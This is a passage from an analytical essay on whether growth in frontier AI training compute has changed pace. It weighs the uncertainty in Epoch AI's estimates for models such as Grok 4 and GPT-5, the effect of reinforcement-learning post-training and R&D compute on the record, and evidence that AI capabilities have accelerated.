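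The delay would be shorter if we knew that growth had changed pace without a jump. The new line would then have to start where the old one ended, which would halve the error in its slope and cut the delays for notable models by more than a third. The frontier columns already include some of this benefit, because their interval comes from a fit with a kink instead of a jump. With the interval from Epoch AI's fit with a jump, the delay for a halving rises from 2.3 years to 2.7.

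We can apply the same formula to the two earlier changes. Epoch AI's current list has 28 notable models from 2010 through 2013, or seven a year. At that pace, an observer who already knew the old growth rate would have had an even chance of recognising the 2010 acceleration after about four years, in early 2014. A real observer would have needed longer, because some of those models became notable only after later papers cited them. The change in January 2018 was smaller, with growth at the frontier slowing from about 6.5x to 4.2x a year, and the formula gives a delay of a little over three years. Lohn reported that slowdown in 2023 and Epoch AI in 2024.

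### Where the record stands

The most obvious recent date for a change is September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. If growth at the frontier had halved or doubled then, we would have an even chance of detecting it by early 2027, as long as new estimates kept becoming available. But Epoch AI's list of notable models ends in September 2025. One year of frontier data gives a margin of error of about one order of magnitude in either direction, so it could rule out almost nothing.

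The published growth rates show no sign of a new era. But Epoch AI's latest figure for frontier language models, 5x a year since 2020, is an average over more than six years, so a change in the last year or two would barely affect it.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 had then held the record for 14 months, which is not in itself a sign of a slowdown. On the current list, GNMT, ResNeXt-101, GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra each held the record for 14 to 19 months.

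The Grok 4 figure is less certain than its prominence suggests. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train Grok 4, at a cost of $490 million. It started from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and made an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. Both steps rely mainly on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

The two published figures are also a little hard to reconcile. At the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 246 million hours would give 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so 5 × 10²⁶ implies a utilisation of 57%, above the 30–50% that Epoch AI calls typical for large runs. At 40%, Grok 4 would have used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the list gives for Grok 3. Faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run might explain the difference.

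Neither the list nor the September summary gives an estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI noted in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that data on closed frontier models had been limited since early 2025.

If the largest training run had kept growing 4.2x a year from Grok 4, it would have reached almost 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. OpenAI probably had enough chips for a run that size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s (90% interval 1.3 to 2.2 million). About half of that, running for three months at 40% utilisation, would have been enough. The trend could therefore have continued unseen, but having the capacity doesn't mean that any company used it for a single run.

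### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller

Each new whole-numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute to continue the pattern. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

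Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to a change in method. Most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which refines the model. In 2024, researchers found ways to improve models much more through post-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that a model trained with these techniques can reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining.

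In one illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, an equally good model would need only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

That explains how OpenAI could make a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time. Scaling up post-training takes many experiments and a large supply of suitable tasks, and both are harder to manage with a larger model. Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, so OpenAI was under pressure to release a new model soon. It scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

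Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no public compute estimate settles the question.

GPT-5 also shows why the best model should not be assumed to be the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, or growth of under 1.6x a year. Epoch AI estimated that over the same period, compute grew 5x a year among the models trained with the most. Someone who followed only the best-known models could have concluded that an era had ended while it was continuing among the largest ones.

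### Estimates without disclosure

Companies disclose least about some of their largest models, and waiting for more data doesn't correct the resulting bias. If developers disclosed no runs above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the record would flatten however fast training compute grew. Figures missing at random would matter less, because halving the number of frontier models with estimates would then lengthen the delay in recognising a new era by only about a quarter.

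In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. For eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no numerical estimate, only a judgement that they were probably above the threshold, so they can't be included in a fitted trend.

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some undisclosed models from their test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because they may perform better with the same training compute. It also declined to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because training methods had improved since the comparison models were released, so a high score would have led to an overestimate of its compute.

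Revisions can be about as large as these errors. That list gave GPT-4.5 as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the current figure. The difference equals about ten months of growth at the frontier. Epoch AI also lowered its figure for Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Since only three models on the current list exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a few changes like these could create or remove an apparent change of trend.

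### What a count of the final run misses

Post-training used to take so little compute that counting it hardly mattered. At 1% of the total, including it makes no visible difference on a logarithmic graph. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, include post-training in the final run.

Compute for reinforcement learning can grow for a while with little effect on the total, then change it very quickly. Suppose pretraining takes a constant 100 units of compute, while post-training starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites as one estimate. The total rises from 101 units to 110 after four months, 200 after eight and 1,100 after twelve. On a graph of final runs, this would look like a pause followed by a jump, although both components had constant growth rates. Epoch AI thought such fast growth could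 not last much more than a year, because by then each further increase would mean multiplying the entire training budget.

Grok 4 may be an early example. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If the two models had identical pretraining, Epoch AI's current estimates imply that reinforcement learning rose from about 5% of total training compute to about a third. The total rose only 1.4-fold.

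A shift to reinforcement learning can make training compute appear to fall. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts, which keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, and their appendix uses an even lower range. At the middle of these ranges, a chip-hour of reinforcement learning yields less than half as many FLOP as a chip-hour of pretraining. A developer could therefore spend as much on chips as before and have a lower compute figure recorded in the database.

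Counts of training compute leave out most of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Final training runs for released models accounted for about $500 million of that, or 9.6%. The rest went to scaling experiments, basic research, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released.

The $5 billion figure depends partly on how Epoch AI interpreted press reports. These gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research spread over several years. Epoch AI took "several" to mean two, and so counted $2 billion for research. The reports drew on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The GPT-4.5 estimate assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Even if either total were wrong by a factor of two, final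 runs would still be well below half of the spending.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, using figures published for their stock-market listings. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The final runs' share of FLOP may be higher, because experiments usually use chips less efficiently than a carefully prepared final run.

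The final run's share must be stable for the run to be a good indicator, but it doesn't need to be large. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If each dollar bought 1.49x as much computing power, Epoch AI's recent average, research and development compute grew 2.7-fold. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled while the part used for research and development fell from about 74% to about half, which gives the same growth.

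If final training runs had kept a constant share of OpenAI's compute, they would also have grown 2.7x, less than the 4.2x frontier trend. If their share had risen from 10% to 16%, they would have kept up with the trend. No company publishes this share from year to year, so a real slowdown and a temporary preference for experiments would look the same in the record.

Generated data also makes training compute harder to define. Epoch AI asks whether a model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. AlphaGo Zero's self-play games raise a similar problem.

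One alternative is to count all the computing power that a developer uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about 4x each year. That matches the older trend in training compute and shows no sign of a break. But the estimates cover only two yearly changes at one company, and a growing share of the computing power they count is used to serve customers. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over time.

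### Faster progress in what models can do

The performance of AI models is easier to observe than their training compute, because outsiders can test a model as soon as they have access to it. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, had grown 90% faster since April 2024. Its April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, examined this more carefully with four measures:

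- the Capabilities Index
- the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time
- an index of mathematical ability built from several tests
- a similar index for WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code

For the last two, Epoch AI used a statistical model that estimates both each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability, to put results from different tests on one scale. The eight candidates were a straight line, a line with at most one break, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and five curves that accelerate smoothly. Epoch AI judged them mainly by how well they predicted the next six months.

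The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. In the best-performing description, reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These conclusions held when Epoch AI used only record-setting models, only the main releases from three large companies, or daily values instead of individual releases.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent reinforcement learning has targeted. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect. The other measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress in other areas may not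 have sped up as much.

Separate lines for two kinds of model are also hard to treat as two eras, because developers released both kinds during the same months. The label "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived together, including more reinforcement learning and more computation each time a model answers a question. The computation used to answer questions is not training compute.

Even a well-established break in capabilities would not imply a break in training compute. If the new post-training techniques can replace nine-tenths of a model's pretraining, they improve models as much as 1.6 years of growth in frontier training compute would, without any increase in that compute. Capabilities also sped up around 2024, at a time when most of the best models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

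Estimating a model's training compute from its test scores could make an acceleration in capabilities look like an acceleration in compute. If better methods raise the scores, the estimate rises even though the compute hasn't. Epoch AI avoids this for reasoning models by not making such estimates, but that leaves many of the most capable models out of the compute record.
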